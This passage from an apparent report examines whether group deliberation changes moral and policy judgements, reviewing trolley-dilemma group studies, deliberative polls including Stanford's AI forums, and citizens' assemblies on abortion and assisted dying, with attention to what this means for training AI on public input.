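In *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, Curseu, Fodor and colleagues (2020) had 221 people decide ten dilemmas alone and then in small groups. As in Munich, the groups were somewhat more utilitarian than their average member but less so than their most utilitarian member, who averaged 4.76 in the Munich study. The groups' decisions therefore stayed within the range of views their members already held.

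Curseu and colleagues found that groups whose members' initial views were further apart reached less utilitarian verdicts. Disagreement about the substance of a case was associated with more utilitarian verdicts, and behaviour that broke the group's norms was associated with less utilitarian ones. These findings are all associations, and they concern only the group's verdict, because the researchers did not ask members for their private views afterwards.

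### Groups that became less utilitarian

Support for diverting the trolley fell after the Japanese students thought about the case alone. Hashimoto and colleagues then put them into 36 groups of three or four to discuss it for about five minutes. The groups did not have to agree, and each student then gave a third verdict individually. Support fell again, from 43.7% to 37.0%.

That was a net loss of eight students, following a loss of eleven after private thought. The study had no control group that answered three times without talking, so the second loss could have been a continuation of the earlier trend. A questionnaire between the first two verdicts may also have influenced the students. It asked whether they agreed with statements such as "I do not want to be responsible for victimizing one person", which could have given them a new reason for inaction. The researchers acknowledged that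 repeated questioning may have affected the answers.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision-Making*, found that young adults in China gave fewer utilitarian verdicts in groups than alone, but adolescents did not. They recruited 99 adults aged 18 to 26 and 84 adolescents aged 12 to 16, who took part online in groups of three people who knew one another. Each person first decided alone whether to divert the trolley in the switch case and whether to push the man in the footbridge case. Each group then had to reach a unanimous decision on each case, and most did so within five minutes.

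Groups can differ from individuals here even if nobody persuades anybody. Suppose members settle every disagreement by majority vote. A group of three then chooses to act whenever at least two members want to. If a share p of individuals would act and the groups form at random, the share of groups that act is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is lower than p when most individuals oppose acting, and higher than p when most favour it. The third column below shows the formula's results for the individual answers.

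| | Individuals who would act | Groups expected to act under majority voting | Groups that chose to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, switch | 45.5% | 43% | 35.5% (11 of 31) |
| Adults, footbridge | 24.2% | 15% | 3.0% (1 of 33) |
| Adolescents, switch | 77.4% | 87% | 84.6% (22 of 26) |
| Adolescents, footbridge | 54.8% | 57% | 60.7% (17 of 28) |

Three of the four results are close to what majority voting would produce. The exception is the adults' verdict on the footbridge. Majority voting would have led about five of their 33 groups to choose to push the man, but only one did. Friends probably agree with one another more than strangers do, which would raise the expected number and widen the gap. With so few groups, chance could still account for some of it.

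Many adolescents changed their verdicts, although the net change was small. In the footbridge case, 19% joined a group decision to push after deciding against it alone, and 13% did the reverse.

Jiang and colleagues had participants rate how moral each decision was on a seven-point scale, but did not collect private verdicts after the discussion. In the switch case, adults who had wanted to act but joined a group decision not to act rated the group's choice 1.7 points more moral than their own earlier one. The ten adults who had wanted not to act but joined a decision to act rated the group's choice 1.8 points less moral than their own, so they had apparently agreed to something they thought was worse.

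### Groups that cannot agree

*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) examines what separates groups that reach a shared moral verdict from groups that fail to. In two large experiments, people rated how acceptable various acts were and then tried to agree on a rating in groups of three. Two of the researchers described one such session at a TED conference, in a talk whose transcript is on the subtitling site Amara. The groups had two minutes, and the cases included shutting down an AI system that has feelings and choosing a baby's genes for cosmetic reasons.

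Groups that agreed often contained people with extreme views and low confidence, together with someone who was confident in a moderate view. Navajas and colleagues call such a person a "confident gray". A confident gray may think that the objections to choosing a baby's eye colour are real but not very serious. Confident grays had the most influence on the group's rating, and the researchers think they acted as mediators.

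The extreme members' doubts may have mattered as much as the mediator's skill, since unsure people give way more easily. A group's verdict depends partly on how confident each member is. Two groups with the same three opinions could agree on different ratings, or only one might agree at all, so one group's verdict is a poor guide to another's. A rating that three people accept after two minutes may also be a compromise that matches none of their own views.

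### Four explanations and the results they do not fit

Shared responsibility may explain the utilitarian shift. When a group approves of breaking a rule, no single member has to answer for it. Keshmirian cites experiments in which people lied more in groups and said this was because they felt less responsible, not because they wanted to help the others. This explanation fits the Munich group verdicts and their disappearance once people were alone again, but not the Chinese adults, who also shared responsibility and became less willing to push the man. Jiang and colleagues suggest that sharing responsibility made it easier for these adults not to intervene. If shared responsibility can explain a shift in either direction, we can't use it to predict which one will occur.

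Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami prefer a second explanation, that company lowers the stress of approving a rule violation. This hypothesis was not in their preregistered plan, but they tested it in their second experiment by measuring anxiety after each stage. As they expected, anxiety was lower after the group discussion than after the first private ratings. But it was lower still after the last private ratings. If their explanation were right, people should have been most utilitarian at that stage, and they were not. The researchers do not explain this. People may simply have relaxed as the task became familiar. The experiment cannot rule this out because nobody went through the three stages alone.

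Fear of blame would explain the shifts towards inaction. In Hashimoto and colleagues' questionnaire, students' unwillingness to take responsibility was high at the start and rose by the end. The more unwilling students were less likely to divert the trolley, whereas agreement with statements about rights and dignity had no consistent effect. Chinese adult groups that decided not to divert the trolley gave similar reasons. They mentioned the workers' own fault for standing on the tracks ten times and the legal consequences for themselves eight times, but a moral principle or the equal right to life only five times in total. A developer who recorded these verdicts as support for a rule against killing would often have misread them.

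But fear of blame cannot explain why the Munich groups became more utilitarian. Jiang and colleagues point to a difference in the questions. The Munich participants judged what a character had done, while the Chinese participants decided what they themselves would do. People have more obvious reason to worry about blame when the choice is their own. The Japanese students also imagined themselves standing beside the lever, so their answers fit this account. But the experiments also differed in country, scenarios and answer scales, so researchers would have to ask similar groups both questions to learn how much the wording matters.

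The last explanation is that people hear new arguments, which is what deliberation is meant to achieve. The effects of new arguments should last when people answer alone again. The first Munich experiment contradicts this explanation, because after three minutes of discussion private ratings were no different from those for scenarios that nobody had discussed. The second Munich experiment is inconclusive on this point. New arguments could also explain the fall among the Japanese students, if a control group showed that discussion had caused it.

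A later study supports a version of this explanation for group verdicts. In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, someone may approve of killing one person to save five because she cares about the numbers, cares little about the rule against killing, or generally prefers acting to doing nothing. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017), by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues, separates these reasons with a statistical model. Researchers give people several versions of each dilemma, varying whether the benefit of acting outweighs the harm and whether a moral rule forbids or requires acting. Someone who cares about consequences will change her answer when the benefit changes, and someone who cares about rules will change it when the rule does. Someone who dislikes acting will tend to choose inaction in every version.

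*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* used this kind of modelling to compare groups with individuals. Groups were more sensitive to consequences but did not differ from individuals in their sensitivity to moral rules or their reluctance to act. This counts against the stress and shared-responsibility explanations, which both imply that groups mind breaking a rule less. It is consistent with the idea that group members remind one another of what is at stake. But the study measured what groups agreed on, so it does not show that members privately cared more about consequences after the discussion.

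In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin object that the method's model depends on "perverse" answers, in which someone rejects an option that both the rule and the consequences favour. Such answers may only mean that people understood an ambiguous scenario differently from the researchers. If so, groups might score higher on consequences because one member corrects another's misreading of the case. Discussion would then improve people's understanding of the case without changing their moral priorities.

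Discussion therefore does not shift verdicts on these dilemmas in a consistent direction. Group verdicts became more utilitarian in Munich and in Curseu and colleagues' study, but less utilitarian among the Chinese adults. A developer could not correct single-round votes for the lack of discussion by making every answer slightly more or less utilitarian. Few of these experiments collected private verdicts afterwards, which would show whether people's own judgements had changed. The conversations also lasted between two and five minutes per case and gave people no facts to learn, so they supplied little more than the opposing reasons, one of the three parts of a considered judgement.

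## What deliberative polls measure and find

Deliberative polls give people much more information and time than the laboratory groups had. Participants get a briefing, can question experts and often have a whole weekend for discussion.

### The procedure and the estimate

America in One Room, a poll in Dallas in September 2019, shows how the method works. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe these steps:

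1. Researchers recruit a stratified random sample, and everyone answers a questionnaire before seeing any material.
2. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the issues checks it for accuracy and balance.
3. Researchers assign participants at random to small groups. A trained moderator takes each group through the competing arguments without revealing a view.
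4. Each group agrees on questions, which it puts to a panel of experts with opposing positions.
5. Participants answer the original questionnaire again, in confidence.

The groups never vote, not even by a show of hands, because the organisers want to limit the pressure to conform. A control group answers both questionnaires but gets no briefing and joins no discussion.

If P₁ and P₂ are the participants' average answers before and after, and C₁ and C₂ are the control group's, then

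estimated effect = (P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

In Dallas, for example, people rated their feelings towards each party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Among the Democrats who took part, the average rating of the Republican Party rose 13.1 degrees, from 19.5 to 32.6. Among Democrats in the control group, it fell 0.7 degrees, from 21.8 to 21.1. The estimated effect is the difference between these two changes, 13.1 − (−0.7) = 13.8 degrees.

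The subtraction removes any shift that both groups share, such as a reaction to the week's news. Random wavering mostly cancels out in the averages, but so do real changes of mind in opposite directions, because the estimate measures only net change.

The estimate also assumes that opinions in the two groups would have changed in the same way without the event, but the groups differed from the start. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that the share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points higher in the control group, which was also slightly more conservative. These differences are unlikely to explain a large shift over a single weekend, but they matter more when researchers compare the groups a year later. Finally, the estimate covers the whole event, so it cannot separate the effect of the briefing from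 that of the discussions, the experts or four days with strangers.

### America in One Room

The polling organisation NORC recruited 526 registered voters, of whom 523 finished, and a control group of 844. The Helena Group Foundation, which helped convene the event, funded the research. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of these, Republicans and Democrats were deeply divided: most Republicans leaned one way and most Democrats the other, and at least 15% of each party gave the most extreme rating on its own side. The table shows average ratings for some of these 26 proposals before and after the weekend.

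| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | 7.9 → 5.3 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Keep protecting people whose parents brought them to the US illegally as children | 4.6 → 6.1 | 8.7 → 9.3 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.2 → 6.2 | 7.2 → 8.6 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond to use at 18 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 6.8 → 3.5 |
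| Raise the minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour | 3.3 → 2.6 | 8.3 → 6.3 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 4.6 → 4.6 | 6.4 → 6.5 |
| Repeal the estate tax | 5.7 → 5.4 | 3.3 → 3.3 |

Some of these shifts are very large. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home first fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for the newborns' bond fell from 62% to 21%. The control group's answers hardly changed. The participants' average answers to the two tax questions at the bottom of the table also barely changed.

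The two parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. Republicans mostly moved towards Democrats on immigration, while Democrats moved towards Republicans on several expensive economic programmes. People who started at 0 or 10 moved inwards on all 26 proposals. Some of that movement would happen without deliberation, because someone at the end of a scale can only move one way. But the movement was still statistically significant on all 26 after the researchers accounted for the control group.

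Fishkin and colleagues had reason to expect the opposite, since discussion can also drive opposing camps further apart. They argue that many partisans had only ever heard their own side's case until balanced material and mixed groups exposed them to the other one. Because the shifts went in both directions, the weekend as a whole probably didn't favour one party, but the briefing could still have been unbalanced on particular issues. The advisory committee is meant to prevent one-sided material, like the article in the course on eating meat, but the size of a shift can't show whether it succeeded.

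### Ten months and a year later

In July 2020, participants and controls answered the policy questions again. Fishkin and colleagues averaged each person's answers to the 26 divisive questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average had dropped from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend. Ten months later it was 4.01, a reversal of about 70% of the shift. On the economy, it had risen from 4.26 to 4.79 and then fallen back to 4.34. The small shift to the left on health care, however, remained. After the researchers adjusted for changes in the control group, the long-term effects on policy views seemed to disappear.

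Fishkin and colleagues argue that a deliberative poll is still a valid form of public consultation if participants' opinions later revert. The poll measures what people think when the arguments are fresh, before memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news sources. Their argument is reasonable if participants forgot the arguments, but less so if they changed their minds back because they later met better ones. The policy scores would look the same in both cases, and the answers of a model trained on participants' views at the end of the deliberation would soon differ from what those participants think.

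In October 2020, 59.5% of participants said they would vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% in the control group. The researchers attribute the difference to a "civic awakening", because participants also followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. If so, the weekend influenced what people did long after most of their policy answers had drifted back. Konya and colleagues judge by conduct, so by their standard this effect is more important than another questionnaire result.

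It is unclear how much of the gap the weekend caused, because participants were more liberal than the controls from the start. The researchers used the control group to predict participants' votes from their initial characteristics. The predictions were close for most participants but underestimated Biden support among those slightly left of centre, so the initial differences do not seem to explain the whole gap. But the change in policy views over the weekend, the route most relevant to considered judgement, raised the probability of voting for Biden by only about two percentage points on average, and by about five in that group.

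*Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, an essay in Persuasion by proponents of the method, reports a similar effect on voting after a 2021 poll on climate and energy. It also claims that the Dallas participants voted overwhelmingly in line with their post-deliberation preferences. In the 2024 paper, however, their votes matched their July 2020 views more closely than their views when they left Dallas.

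### Reading or talking

Sending raters a briefing is cheaper than holding a weekend of discussion, so it matters which of them changes people's minds. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, tested this during a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. The poll covered a proposed airport expansion, which was already a prominent local issue, and revenue sharing, which was not. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing before the airport, and the other half discussed the airport first.

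Halfway through, everyone had received the invitation and the briefing and had met the other participants, but only half had formally discussed revenue sharing. The discussion therefore probably caused any difference between the two halves on that issue at that point. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by a research centre specialising in randomised trials, attributes most of the change in opinions on revenue sharing to the formal deliberations. They had a smaller effect on opinions about the airport, probably because people had already heard the arguments.

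The experiment was small. According to J-PAL, 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed took part, so each half had fewer than 70. It also tested the formal sessions as a whole, so the effect could have come from fellow participants or from the experts who answered their questions. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that most people who only read opposing reasons keep their first decision. Fishkin and colleagues cite this experiment and a later one by Justin Sandefur and colleagues as evidence that information alone changes opinions little or not at all. Developers who only send raters a balanced fact sheet should therefore not expect the shifts seen in Dallas.

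J-PAL notes that other deliberative polls have also found larger changes on less prominent issues, which would suggest large shifts on questions about AI that few people have considered. But some of the largest shifts in Dallas were on immigration, which was among the most prominent issues in American politics in 2019. Prominence may matter less than whether people have heard the other side, and many may not have on a bitterly partisan issue.

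### Whether deliberation makes preferences easier to combine

Even if deliberation leaves people disagreeing, it might make their disagreement easier to turn into a decision. Suppose three people rank what a chatbot should do when a user asks how to fast for two weeks:

- Jonas: refuse, answer with warnings, answer in full.
- Kate: answer with warnings, answer in full, refuse.
- Leo: answer in full, refuse, answer with warnings.

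Jonas and Leo prefer refusing over giving warnings. Jonas and Kate prefer giving warnings over answering in full. Kate and Leo prefer answering in full over refusing. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the group votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the third, whoever sets the order can decide the result. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a cycle, because it gives each option a single score. Fitted to these votes, it would score all three options equally and predict a 50–50 split on every pair, although every vote was 2–1.

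The circle disappears if everyone's preferences are *single-peaked* along the same line. Here the line orders the options by how much help they give, from refusing to answering with warnings to answering in full. A ranking is single-peaked on this line if the person has one favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Jonas's and Kate's rankings fit, but Leo's does not, because he puts the middle option last. If he moved refusing to the bottom, all three rankings would fit. Answering with warnings, the favourite of the median voter, Kate, would then beat each alternative 2–1, even though all three people would still have different favourites.

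In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues measured how close a group is to this condition by the largest share of its members whose rankings fit a single line. For Jonas, Kate and Leo, the share is two thirds at first, the lowest possible with three options and no ties, and 1 after Leo's change. In their data from several deliberative polls, the share rose after deliberation, and it rose more on less prominent issues and among people who knew more about the issue at the end. Participants did not generally come to agree more about which option was best.

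List and colleagues think that people often come to agree on what the choice is about, for example that energy policy trades cost against pollution. They call this *meta-agreement*. But they acknowledge that people could also produce single-peaked preferences by copying politicians they support. The link between single-peaked preferences and knowledge is evidence for meta-agreement, though people who know a lot after a poll may have known a lot before it. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, repeated earlier computer simulations by Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy, in which simulated people only adjust their rankings in response to each other's. The simulated preferences could become closer to single-peaked even though the simulation contained no shared understanding of the issue.

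Preferences that are easier to combine are not necessarily better. Leo may rank warnings last because he finds them patronising and thinks a chatbot should either trust an adult or stay out of it. His ranking is sensible, but it is based on respect for the user rather than the amount of help. If discussion led him to judge the options only by how much help they give, the group would have a clear winner, but the result would no longer reflect his concern for respecting the user.

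### Polls about AI

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has applied the method to AI. Its *Navigating the Future of AI* describes a forum on chatbots that the lab ran with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. The forum had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with a control group in each country. Participants met by video in 166 groups of about ten, and software moderated the discussions. The questions included whether chatbots should seem human, whether they should use people's past conversations and online activity, and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them.

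After the forum, participants viewed AI's impact more positively, especially those who had been unfamiliar with AI, and the attitudes of users and non-users were closer together. These results concern AI in general. The lab's summary gives no figures for the separate proposals, so it does not establish how much, if at all, opinion changed on chatbot romances, for example.

A second forum, in November 2025, was about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. It involved six companies (Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft) and 503 people in the United States and India. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also wanted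 agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of assuming them. The summary gives no before-and-after figures for these views and mentions no control group, so it is better evidence of what participants thought than of how deliberation changed their views.

The companies made few commitments, and none undertook to follow the participants' conclusions. Before the event, in *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab promised public findings and webinars about them, and told companies that the forum would show them what users want and help them win users' trust. A Meta vice-president said that such forums help "inform how we innovate". Afterwards, Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored areas the company already focused on. The lab listed the companies as participants in its announcements but did not state who paid.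 Meta and the lab have also published results from a forum on how proactive and personalised agents should be, and the lab has announced another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the third poll, held in October 2025. In it, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered proposals from Colorado's consumer AI act, which covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as employment, health care and housing. The control groups had 273 and 67 members respectively. With 52 people, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and subtracting the control group's change adds more uncertainty. The Colorado sample could therefore reveal a large drop in support, like the one for the newborns' bond, but not a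 modest shift.

The two industry forums also took place online, whereas the Dallas participants met in person. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* treats it as an open question whether software moderators can produce the same effects. The software prompts quiet participants and moves the group to the next subject. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* describes a group of about a dozen, observed by its reporter, in which one man mistook the software's voice for that of a member of Fishkin's team. The article calls the group disproportionately old and white. A small group can be lopsided by chance even when the full sample is not, but its members still don't hear the views of people who aren't there.

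### How many of the shifts are moral

Few questions in these polls resemble the dilemmas of the earlier experiments. Of the 26 divisive proposals in Dallas, perhaps three raise a mainly moral question, about what the country owes refugees, undocumented immigrants and people who arrived illegally as children. Taxes and health insurance also raise questions of fairness, but opinions on them depend heavily on what a policy would cost and whether it would work. Among the chatbot questions, the one about romantic relationships comes closest to a moral judgement, though the answer depends partly on whether such relationships harm people.

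Opinions on the three immigration proposals were among those that changed most. Republican support for each changed by between 25 and 39 percentage points, which shows that people's views on value-laden questions can shift, though their underlying values may have stayed the same. A Republican who always wanted to shelter people in real danger might accept more refugees after learning how officials screen them. Some participants also talked about undocumented relatives and acquaintances. These stories may have corrected other participants' beliefs about immigrants, or led them to give immigrants' interests more weight.

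The economic shifts look more like changes in beliefs about policy. Democrats in Dallas worried about the national debt and about imposing one minimum wage on regions with different conditions. Someone can have these doubts and still want to help poor families as much as before.

To tell whether deliberation changed people's principles or only their view of a policy, researchers could ask about both before and after. If support for the newborns' bond fell but agreement that poor children deserve a better start did not, people probably changed their minds about the bond's cost or effectiveness. A model trained only on their answers about the bond would still oppose a cheaper version, while one also trained on their answers about the principle might not.

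## What citizens' assemblies have concluded on moral questions

Citizens' assemblies have taken on questions that are more plainly moral than most of those in deliberative polls. An assembly in Ireland considered when a woman should be allowed to end a pregnancy, and assemblies in France and England considered whether doctors should be allowed to help patients die.

Unlike deliberative polls, these assemblies lasted weeks or months and ended in votes on joint recommendations. The Irish members spent five weekends on abortion, and the French members met for 27 days. The Irish and English organisers chose secret ballots.

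Many assemblies do not survey their members at the start and have no control group, so researchers cannot calculate the effect as they do for a deliberative poll. Suppose a poll puts public support for a policy at 50%, and 65% of an assembly votes for it on the last day. If P is the public's support, S the members' support when they arrived and F their support at the end, then

F − P = (F − S) + (S − P)

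The first term on the right is the members' net change of mind, and the second is how far they differed from the public before they began. Without S, the 15-point gap could be all persuasion, all selection, or, for example, 25 points of selection partly offset by 10 points of persuasion in the other direction. F − P is enough to show whether assemblies reach different verdicts from polls, but showing that members changed their minds requires F − S, which still misses any switches that cancel out.

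### Ireland: abortion

In 1983 Irish voters added an article to the constitution that recognised the "equal right to life" of a pregnant woman and the unborn (Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). By 2016 Irish law allowed abortion only when the woman's life was at risk. Parliament asked an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by the judge Mary Laffoy, to consider the article. The polling company Red C recruited the citizens to match the population in age, sex, social class and region.

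Laffoy described the programme in a statement to a committee of the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2017). Between November 2016 and April 2017 the members heard from 25 experts, 17 advocacy and other groups, and six women whose pregnancies the article had affected. They could also read the roughly 13,000 submissions from the public.

The members voted on the last weekend, after revising some of the ballot papers themselves. The Citizens' Assembly (2017) published the results. Members voted 79 to 12 against keeping the article in full, and 50 to 39 for replacing or amending it rather than deleting it. By 51 to 38, they chose a replacement that would leave abortion law to parliament. The next day, 64% voted to make abortion lawful without restriction as to reason.

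Among that 64%, 48% wanted a time limit of 12 weeks, 44% wanted 22 weeks and 8% wanted no limit. As shares of the whole assembly, these are about 31%, 28% and 5%, while the other 36% did not support abortion without restriction. If members preferred limits closer to their own favourite, 12 weeks was the median position. It would have beaten not allowing abortion without restriction by 64% to 36%, and a 22-week limit by 67% to 33%, though the assembly never voted on those pairs. The law that parliament passed in December 2018 allows abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

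Before that, a parliamentary committee had recommended removing the article outright, according to the Oireachtas's *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution*. The government instead asked voters to replace it with a clause allowing parliament to regulate abortion, which was closer to the assembly's proposal. In the May 2018 referendum, 66.4% voted in favour.

Few assemblies have their conclusions checked in this way. The referendum result suggests that members' views on whether to change the constitution were fairly close to the public's, although voters had by then been through a long campaign. But it is not evidence that members had changed their minds, because the assembly's official results cover only the last weekend, and many members may have arrived wanting change. Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly reconvenes for final time* described the first day's votes as broadly in line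 with recent opinion polls. Laffoy later acknowledged that the results had surprised some sections of society. The two statements are compatible because Newstalk made its comparison before the second day, when members voted on abortion without restriction.

Some of the votes were also too close to support firm conclusions about the wider public. In one, 56% of members preferred replacing or amending the article to deleting it. Even if the members had been a perfect random sample, that figure would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a second assembly might well have chosen deletion.

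### France: the end of life

In 2022 the French prime minister asked a convention of 184 citizens whether the rules on end-of-life care suited the situations that patients face. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), a public advisory body, organised the convention. It recruited members by calling randomly generated telephone numbers and balanced them by sex, age, region, type of urban area, education and occupation. Over nine sessions from December 2022 to April 2023, the members questioned nearly 70 people, including clergy, philosophers, palliative-care staff and speakers from countries that allow assisted dying.

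In the final vote, 76% of members wanted to legalise active help to die, and 23% were opposed. The term covers assisted suicide, in which patients take a lethal drug themselves, and euthanasia, in which someone else administers it. Members agreed less about which to allow. The most popular option, with 40%, was to let patients choose between the two. 28% wanted assisted suicide with euthanasia only as an exception, 10% wanted assisted suicide alone and 3% wanted euthanasia alone.

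The French report records the members' arguments as well as their vote. Partway through, members formed groups according to their opinions, and each group wrote out its own case, including those who wanted the existing law fully applied without further change. The opponents argued that a new law could endanger dependent and disabled people, and that many health workers strongly objected to it. Someone training a model on the result could use the reasons and conditions in these pages, which a tally of yes and no votes leaves out.

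The convention also voted on the main question in February, at the end of its sixth session. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La Convention citoyenne favorable à une aide active à mourir* reports that 75% were in favour and 19% against. Vie-publique.fr's *Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2023) reports that 167 of the 184 members were present. Between February and April, support rose by only one percentage point and opposition by four, mostly because fewer people abstained.

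This stability is weak evidence about deliberation, because by February the members had already heard nearly all the witnesses and formed their opinion groups. They spent much of the remaining time drafting. If testimony changed people's minds, it probably did so between December and February. A ballot on the first day would have been easy to hold and would have shown the net change over that period.

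The day after the convention finished, President Emmanuel Macron promised a bill by the end of that summer, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La Convention citoyenne favorable à une aide active à mourir sous conditions* reported. The bill took much longer. The National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, first passed an assisted dying bill in May 2025, by 305 votes to 199, and sent it to the Senate.

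### England: assisted dying

In 2023 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent policy and research centre, commissioned a much smaller jury, whose organisers did ask about members' views at the start. Its 30 members met for 24 hours in total, mostly online, between April and June 2024, and 28 of them voted at the end. *Exploring public views on assisted dying in England* (Hopkins, Ingram and colleagues, 2025) gives those 28 people's answers when they signed up, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens' Jury* (2024) gives the final vote.

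| Should the law permit assisted dying? | At sign-up | Final vote |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 10 | 16 |
| Agree, less strongly | 7 | 4 |
| Neutral, undecided or don't know | 6 | 1 |
| Disagree, less strongly | 3 | 5 |
| Strongly disagree | 2 | 2 |

Support for a change in the law rose among the jurors from 61% at sign-up to 71% after eight weeks of deliberation. In the project's two surveys of about 2,000 people each, support was 69% before the jury and 70% after. Comparing only the jurors' final result with the surveys would hide the change in the jurors' views because, in the terms of the formula, a net change of about +11 points offset a starting difference of about −8.

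The starting difference came partly from people dropping out. The organisers had selected 34 people, of whom 22 (65%) were in favour. Four withdrew before the start and two were ill on the last day. Five of those six had been in favour.

Dignity in Dying, which campaigns for legalisation, emphasised in *Assisted dying a movement whose time has come* that support had risen from 17 jurors to 20, and strong support from 10 to 16. Opposition also rose, from five to seven. The clearest change was that the undecided group almost disappeared, with supporters making a slightly larger net gain than opponents.

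At least five jurors must have moved between supporting, opposing and being undecided. The true number could be much higher, because the published totals do not link each juror's two answers. Hopkins and colleagues report that some jurors said they had changed their minds several times, but the researchers did not track when these changes happened or what prompted them.

Deliberation may not have caused all of this movement. The question on the sign-up form was whether assisted dying "should be legal", and the options included both "neither agree nor disagree" and "don't know". The question on the final ballot was whether the law should change, and it had a single "undecided" option, which may have reduced the number of people in the middle. There was also no control group to show how many jurors would have changed their answers anyway. When people rated sacrificial dilemmas twice, about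 14% switched sides within a week. At that rate, about four of the 28 jurors would have switched. Public support barely changed between the two surveys, so the news is unlikely to have shifted opinion generally.

The jury's view matched the survey on the main question but not on an important condition. In the second survey, 70% of respondents would have limited assisted dying to people expected to live no more than six months. The jurors were split, and proposals with and without that limit each received eight votes.

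Those eight votes may have come from fewer than eight people, because each juror had five votes for things the law should include and could put several on the same item. This also complicates the final report's statement that jurors did not want assisted dying for intolerable suffering without a terminal condition. A requirement for a terminal condition received 22 votes for and none against, but a proposal to consider intolerable physical suffering also received nine votes for and none against. The tallies show which items jurors prioritised, but not how many would have rejected the others. Anyone turning such recommendations into rules for a model would need a separate yes-or-no vote from each person on each rule.

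In November 2024 the House of Commons backed an assisted dying bill by a majority of 55 at its second reading, the first main debate on a bill. MPs had rejected an earlier bill in 2015 by 330 votes to 118. According to Leah Holmes Consulting's *Evaluation of a Citizens' Jury and survey process* (2025), the committee examining the new bill heard references to the citizens' jury. This is evidence that politicians knew about the jury, but not that it changed any votes.

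### Who accepts an invitation

An assembly can differ from the public before its first meeting because most people invited decline. Suppose the public is evenly divided on abortion, but 4% of those who want a more liberal law accept an invitation and only 2% of those who oppose one do. Of 10,000 people invited, 200 supporters and 100 opponents would accept, so two thirds of the volunteers would favour liberalisation before hearing any evidence. Balancing the volunteers by age, sex and region would not correct this if supporters in every group were more likely to accept.

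In England, the organisers sent letters to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses, and 147 people replied, about 2% of the addresses and less than 2% of the adults living there. In response, the organisers selected the jury partly by opinion, using the first survey to set targets for how many jurors should be for and against. They also paid each juror £440, lent computers to those who needed them and offered help with childcare and translation.

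Selecting by opinion removes the bias in the example above, but the volunteers may still differ from other people with the same opinion. Someone who gives up six evenings and a Saturday to discuss assisted dying may be more curious, more trusting or more open to persuasion than a neighbour who threw the letter away. If so, the jury's results would overstate how much the neighbour's opinion would change. The comparison surveys have a milder form of the same problem, because their respondents had joined an online panel.

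A small group can also lack the people a decision would affect most. About 7% of people in England have a disability that limits their daily activities a lot. The organisers selected two such people, in line with their target, but neither was among the 28 who voted. Four voters had a disability that limited them a little. The absence of voters with a severe disability was a serious gap, because a main argument against assisted dying is that disabled people could come under pressure to use it. Even so, two people could not have spoken for everyone with a severe disability.

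The Irish and French organisers balanced their members by background, not opinion, so their assemblies are more exposed to the bias in the example. Laffoy told parliament that her assembly was representative "within the confines of what is possible" with 99 people. The French organisers claimed only that their members illustrated the diversity of French society. CESE (2022) acknowledged that people in the most precarious circumstances and people from overseas territories could be harder to recruit. CESE paid members and covered their travel, lodging and childcare. These measures make it easier for poorer people to attend, but they do not show whether supporters and opponents of assisted dying were equally likely to accept the invitation.

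### Who chooses the experts

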